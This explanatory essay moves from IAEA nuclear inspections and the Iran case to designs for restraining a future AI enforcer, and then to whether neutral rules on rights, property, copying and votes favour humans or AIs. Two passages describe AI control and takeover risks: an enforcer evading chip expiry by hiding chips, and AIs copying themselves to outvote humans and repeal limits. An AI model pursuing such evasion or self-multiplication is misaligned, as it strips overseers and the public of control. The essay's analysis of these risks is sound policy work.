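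The agency is small for its job. Its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, about eleven for each of some 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* reports that the agency reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it worked. The other fifteen had agreements on old terms for states with little nuclear material. The IAEA says those terms suspend its right to carry out checks.

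The IAEA's strongest finding, that all nuclear material in a state is in peaceful use, covered only 75 states, or 39 per cent of the total. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) explains that the agency could vouch only for the declared material in another 61, because it was still checking whether they had more.

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but did not uncover the secret weapons programme the government was running until after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspecting declared material had not been enough, so the agency asked states to sign additional protocols that gave it wider access. By 2024 these were in force in 137 states.

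Inspection works well when a state wants to prove that it is complying. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and opened its records, and inspectors were able to check its account in 1993. Inspectors have also found evidence against an unwilling state. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. But this did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, testing a bomb.

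In Iran, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited nuclear sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of the isotope used in bombs, enough for about ten at the agency's rough figure of 25 kilograms each. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 inspectors still could not establish where the uranium was. Their goal is to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth within a month (IAEA, 2025). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks began before they could visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where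 the plant is. None of this proves that Iran has diverted any nuclear material.

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then other states had acted on their own. The Business Times reports that military action has twice followed the agency's findings, and that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Iran now argues it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat. Enforcement did not stay mild even though the inspectors were unarmed, because armed governments decided for themselves when to act. Inspectors then lost most of their access.

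An AI inspectorate could adopt some of this system, because inspectors can count large chips much as they count fuel rods. Monthly checks can work for uranium because it can't be duplicated and takes time to turn into a bomb, but they would be far too slow for an AI model stored in a file that anyone with access could copy in an afternoon.

### Vetoes and secrecy

Governments could divide the power to use force among several bodies that can veto one another. Suppose all five members of a council must approve each use of force. If each member mistakenly approves one abusive action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the council approves only 1 abuse in 100,000. But if each also mistakenly blocks one necessary action in ten, the council approves only 59 per cent of necessary actions. If it needed only three of the five votes, it would approve about 99 per cent of necessary actions and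 less than 1 per cent of abuses.

The good results in this example depend on the members making different mistakes. If they all rely on the same AI adviser, or belong to the same alliance, five votes may be little more reliable than one. Great powers are also unlikely to accept a system in which the others can outvote them. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block sanctions or the use of force, including against itself.

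Diplomats got around this veto in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran by arranging for UN sanctions to return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. No permanent member could therefore veto their return. European governments used the mechanism in 2025, and it worked as intended, but Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran responded by halting an inspection agreement it had signed earlier the same month.

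Another restraint is to limit what inspectors learn. Arms-control researchers have built prototypes of sealed devices that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so inspectors can confirm what it is without learning how it works. A similar device in a data centre might report only whether a training run had broken a limit. This could make inspection acceptable to a government that fears spies or air strikes.

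False alarms would limit how much privacy such devices could protect. Suppose they check a million sites every week and give a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks. That is 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year. If there are only five real violations a year, about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Officials would have to either ignore most alarms or investigate each one by looking at what the device was supposed to hide. Checking only the few hundred largest data centres would make the number of alarms manageable but would miss smaller projects.

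### Expiry dates and law-abiding machines

An enforcer's mandate could also expire unless governments renewed it. On its own, an expiry date is open to de Jasay's objection, because the enforcer could ignore it. Physical controls would be harder to ignore. Governments could put the enforcer's own computers under Buterin's system of weekly approval for AI chips, so that the computers stopped working when the mandate expired. This would work only if the enforcer couldn't make or hide other chips, which would be hard to ensure when it had the best AI. An attacker could also wait for the mandate to lapse, or bribe one of the bodies that had to renew it.

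The enforcer's AI systems might refuse to take part in abuses of power. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. An automated police force built this way would refuse an illegal order to arrest the opposition, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide when they refuse to cooperate. Since one model can run many thousands of police machines, this protection might even be more reliable than depending on enough individuals to refuse. But a single hidden flaw in the model, or a secret instruction from someone who helped to train it, would affect every machine at once.

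An AI that obeys the law protects people only as well as the law does. A ruler who controlled the legislature could legalise an arrest before ordering it. Designers could prevent this by making the AI refuse certain amendments, but that would lock in any mistakes in the first version of the law. They could instead make amendments slow, require several independent legislatures to consent to them, and give someone other than those legislatures the power to renew the enforcer's chips. Anyone who wanted to turn the enforcer into a government would then have to capture many bodies at once. But the legislatures would also take years to forbid a new weapon the original law didn't cover.

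## Are neutral ground rules neutral in their results?

Even an enforcer that never exceeded its mandate would have to enforce particular rules about who owns things and who has rights. Two such rules can lead to very different worlds even if both apply to everyone and favour no way of life, which are the grounds on which supporters of minimal designs usually defend them as neutral.

### Three kinds of neutrality

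Liberal philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning ideas of what makes a life worth living. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes several meanings of neutrality. A policy has neutrality of justification if the case for it does not depend on judging one way of life better than another. It has neutrality of aim if officials are not trying to make any way of life more or less successful. It has neutrality of effect if it does not make any way of life more successful relative to its rivals.

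Suppose legislators have no opinion about which religion is true, but give the largest church special privileges because they expect this to increase trust in the state. Their reasons are neutral, yet most people would call the policy biased. Requiring neutrality of effect would rule out this policy, but also almost everything else a liberal state does. Even freedom of speech and religion makes dull or unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, because people can leave them.

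In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz took neutrality to mean helping or hindering everyone to the same degree, and argued that governments should instead promote valuable ways of life. Other critics complained that liberal states favour individualists over people whose lives centre on a community. Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) replied that this complaint misreads liberal theory, because Rawls had promised neutral reasons for laws, not equal results. Rawls later agreed that neutrality of effect was impossible, because any constitution influences which ways of life attract followers. The dispute continues, and Tahzib (2019) defends an account of neutrality that includes reasons, intentions and consequences.

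Hayek claimed neutrality only for the reasons and aims of his end-independent rules, since he denied that anyone could judge rules by what they deliver to particular people. Nozick similarly held that a ban is not biased merely because it burdens some people more than others, as long as there is an independent reason for it. MacAskill promises more when he describes viatopia as a society in which many different moral points of view can flourish, because whether they flourish depends on the effects of the rules.

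Patten proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives to each way of life instead of how each one fares. His example is a public field that any group may book for any sport. If a town has hundreds of softball players and only a handful of cricketers, the cricketers may never get a game, but the town has treated both groups alike. Patten's argument that this is fair relies on people already having a just share of resources. That can't be taken for granted in a settlement with advanced AI, because the settlement would determine the shares.

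### What property rules do

The American legal scholar Robert Hale denied that a government could enforce property rights and otherwise leave people alone. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) points out that the law protects owners not just from violence but also from strangers using their things peacefully. So somebody who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying the owner to lift a legal ban on eating them.

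A worker without property faces a more serious version of this. The law forbids eating food that belongs to somebody else, and the worker can't grow food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land and the machines. So the worker has to accept some employer's terms. But employers also need workers, who can threaten to leave, and customers, who can keep their money. Hale called income "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons" and concluded that incomes depend on the relative strength of these threats.

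*Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on the revival of Hale's argument, observes that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both now use it against capitalism. Hale insisted that calling an arrangement coercive does not condemn it, and he thought that handing a factory to public officials or a union would only transfer the power to different people. One can object that he stretched the word, since a worker with ten job offers is hardly coerced in the way a worker with one is. But his argument still explains how advanced AI could change people's bargaining power without any change in the law. Owners would keep their power to exclude people, because it comes from the law. Workers' power to stop working has no such legal source, and their threat to use it becomes worthless if AI can do the work.

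Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about property, partly because of the Coase theorem, under which people will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start, provided that bargaining costs nothing and everyone is fully informed. Suppose a data centre would gain 100 by taking a river's water, and a town would lose 60. If the data centre has the right to the water, the town would pay at most 60 to stop it, so the data centre takes the water. If the town has the right, the data centre buys it for between 60 and 100.

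The data centre gets the water in both cases, but the town is 60 worse off in the first and up to 40 better off in the second. Bargaining makes the result efficient, but the initial assignment of the right still determines how wealth is divided, and it can also determine who gets the water. A town that would not sell for less than 150 but can raise only 40 in cash keeps the water if it starts with the right, but otherwise cannot afford to buy it.

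Goldstein and Salib cite research on a "Coasean singularity", in which AI would make bargaining so easy that bargaining would remove nearly all inefficiency. The main question left would be who starts with what.

### Who has rights, and who owns what nobody has claimed?

Any settlement between people and AI systems has to resolve at least four questions about starting positions. The table gives two possible rules for each, and none of the eight mentions a particular person, species or way of life.

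| Question | One neutral-sounding rule | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds rights? | Anyone who can make and keep agreements | Anyone who can suffer |
| Who owns unclaimed resources? | Whoever claims them first | Everyone, in equal shares |
| Who may create new minds? | Anyone, as many as they can support | Anyone, but only one every 25 years |
| How do copies vote? | One vote for each mind | One vote for an original and all its copies together |

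A trading program might feel nothing, while a digital mind might be able to suffer but not to bargain. If rights depend on the ability to make agreements, the program could own the computer that runs the mind, and the mind would be part of the program's property. If rights depend on the ability to suffer, the mind is protected and the program is somebody's tool. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, which rests on human safety, fits the first rule better, because only an AI that can bargain can keep the peace by trading. The second rule would give great power to whoever decides which machines can suffer, since nobody has a reliable test.

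Granting rights to any group that demands them might let governments avoid both tests, but it would leave out beings that can't or don't make demands. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Developers could also design digital minds never to complain, even about servitude, so this rule would let developers decide which digital minds got rights.

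The rules for unclaimed resources differ mainly in who gets paid. Suppose 100 people live near an unowned asteroid, and the company best able to mine it would pay 800 for it. That company ends up mining the asteroid whether the rule is first claim or equal shares. Under first claim, whoever gets there first sells the asteroid and keeps the 800. Under equal shares, each person sells a hundredth of it and gets 8.

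Goldstein and Salib defend first claim because clear titles to medium-sized pieces tend to put resources to good use. People have little reason to improve what everyone owns, while a buyer who must assemble many tiny shares faces high costs and possibly an owner who refuses to sell. They also argue that an early lead need not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a firm that grows too powerful.

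The argument about titles is a good one. If negotiating with 100 owners cost 200, equal shares would waste a quarter of the asteroid's price. But this is a reason to sell the asteroid as a whole, not to give it to the first claimant for nothing. The 100 people could sell it to the company at auction and still receive 8 each.

A firm can lose its market, as happened in oil and steel, but a founder who has already sold out keeps the money. New oilfields helped weaken Standard Oil's position, but once every reachable star system has an owner, nobody can find more, so competition would have to come from better ways of using them.

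### Copies and votes

A rule about reproduction can apply equally to everyone and still favor either AIs, which can copy themselves in minutes, or humans, who take decades to raise a child. If copying were unlimited, an AI whose copies doubled in number every month would outnumber eight billion people in 33 months, provided it could pay for the computers. If each mind could create only one other mind every 25 years, there would probably still be only one AI after 33 months. Few human families would notice that limit, since two parents could have two children in 25 years.

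Differences in growth could instead help altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, and might have more children. But the same habits could equally favour patient egoists or patient followers of a mistaken ideology. And if people settle the most important questions early, patient groups will not have had time to gain an advantage.

Copying matters more when minds can vote. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a law, with 400 in favour and 600 against, and an AI that supports it makes 200 copies of itself. With one vote for each mind, the law passes by 601 to 600. If the AI and its copies share one vote, it fails by 600 to 401. The shared vote looks fairer here, because the copies are all alike. It looks much less fair after fifty years, when the copies may have become as different from one another as human siblings.

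Under Goldstein and Salib's proposed cap on AI votes, the result depends on where lawmakers set the cap, and the idea of neutrality doesn't determine which percentage they should choose. Suppose humans vote 600 to 400 against a law and the AIs all support it. A cap of 10 per cent of the total vote gives the AIs a combined weight of about 111, and the law fails by 600 to 511. A cap of 20 per cent gives them a weight of 250, and the law passes by 650 to 600.

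Goldstein and Salib also consider denying the vote to AIs built to do what a particular person wants, because such an AI would in effect give that person a second vote. Independent AIs could vote, but the law might require new copies to vary at random in their political views, or require developers to install basic liberal values in them. Random variation would make it harder to win an election by buying computers to run more copies. Installing liberal values would also protect the system, but it means choosing voters for their opinions, and liberals would not accept a government doing that to children.

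### When can trade undo the first division?

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people with very different values could all get a future they consider close to the best possible. They do not expect everyone to end up agreeing, even with superintelligent advisers. Moral reflection may be like two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences, in which kinds of mind, produce the most of it.

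They place more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Some goods can also serve two sets of values at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

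How much the initial division matters depends on how easily people can be satisfied. Suppose two groups each start with half of all reachable star systems. The first wants only a particular 1 per cent near Earth, which lies in the second group's half. The second always wants more and does not care where. If the first group trades its entire half for the region it wants, it is fully satisfied and the second group ends up with 99 per cent. The trade could have the same result if the first group had started with only 10 per cent. The starting shares hardly matter here, provided the first group has something to offer.

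Now suppose both groups always want more star systems, value each additional one as much as the last, and are equally willing to wait. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so neither will agree to any trade, and the first division is final whether it is 50–50 or 90–10. Groups can be in this position even when their values look similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that two groups who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

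It is hard to know how many people would be insatiable. Today few people want whole galaxies, and those who care about outcomes on that scale tend to be altruists. But extreme wealth could satisfy people's ordinary wants and leave only the unlimited ones, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among insatiable people as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of this kind, they would be about 1 per cent of the people competing for most of the universe.

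They also doubt that wealth alone would make the winners of the first division generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. People's wants may also change as they grow richer. Modest guarantees could satisfy many people if a bargain were struck soon, but the same people might demand much more once they had everything money can now buy.

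Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument wrongly treats the stock of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would gain by reaching galaxies that a delay would have put out of range. Even after every star system has an owner, people can invent better ways to use them and sell the inventions. The civilisations can do all this without agreeing on what the resources are for.

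Suppose one group has 90 units of resources and the other has 10, and combining their technologies would double the value of every unit. The total value would rise from 100 to 200. If each group's holdings double, they get 180 and 20, and their shares stay the same. If they split the gain of 100 equally, they get 140 and 60, and the smaller group's share rises from 10 to 30 per cent. So cooperation can change the initial shares, even when both groups want as much as possible.

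The longer the smaller group can withhold something the larger group needs, the more it can improve its position. If the larger group's AI could invent the same technology in a year, the smaller group could charge only what it is worth to have the technology a year sooner. Goldstein and Salib think useful inventions might never run out. If they do run out, or if both groups can invent equally well, the smaller group loses this bargaining power and the original owners keep their advantage.

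### Paying people not to do harm

People can make threats as well as trades. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Freedom of contract doesn't by itself exclude such a deal, because Bob agrees to it. Hale had noticed that threats are hard to separate from ordinary offers. People call it a threat when a driver demands $1,000 to stop the car before it hits someone, but rarely when a worker demands wages to come to work. He thought people draw the line by asking whether the person making the demand already had a duty to act. The rule about who holds rights therefore also determines which threats are legal. Offering not to create a billion miserable digital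 minds is extortion if such minds have rights, and a lawful business proposal if they don't.

Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to good uses and 1 per cent to carrying out threats, and each unit of harm counts as much as 100 units of good. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Many people would weigh harm much less heavily, but the example shows why MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prevent threats even at considerable sacrifice. They admit they have not studied the problem in depth. They are also unsure that rival groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since groups willing to make threats would lose by it.

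### Can a biased rule still be fair?

One response is to admit the bias and defend it, as Patten does for liberalism. His neutrality rests on a value that is not neutral, that everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own idea of a good life, and it does not extend to people who would deny others that opportunity. A government could likewise say that it limits copying because it puts the security of living people ahead of the growth of AI populations. Citizens could then debate that priority and check whether the limit serves it. But admitting the bias does not help those it disadvantages, and an AI barred from copying itself would have no more reason to accept the limit than before.

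Another response is to make the rules easy to correct. This works when people can still reverse a rule's effects, as with a voting limit that turns out to be too low, but it works poorly when a rule creates a majority that supports it. After 33 months of free copying and one vote for each mind, AIs could vote down any limit on copying. Starting with a strict limit is more cautious, because a legislature can relax it later. But this also favours the people who hold power now, and they may never choose to relax it.

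Fair procedures are hard to arrange. Representatives could choose the rules before anyone knew who would gain from them, but somebody would first have to decide whether AIs may send representatives, and a developer might have shaped the views of the representatives it sent. The choice of procedure also affects the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that majority rule lets most people ban something they hardly care about, even if a minority values it above all else. They also distinguish procedures that try to give everyone what they want from procedures that pool people's judgements about what is right, since the two can lead to very different outcomes.

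The outcome of any negotiation also depends on what happens if it fails. If countries can claim space on a first-come basis until they reach an agreement, the one with the best rockets can delay the talks while it takes what it wants. Suspending new claims during the talks would remove this advantage but give a similar one to anyone who wanted space left alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend giving easily satisfied groups a small share of resources, because it could bring them close to the best future they can imagine while taking very little from anyone else. If ten such groups each needed 1 per cent, governments could set aside 10 per cent for them before any claims or trade began. None of those groups would then have to outbid a richer one or give in to a threat to get what it needed. The groups that always want more would still have to divide the other 90 per cent, and their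 starting shares would matter far more.
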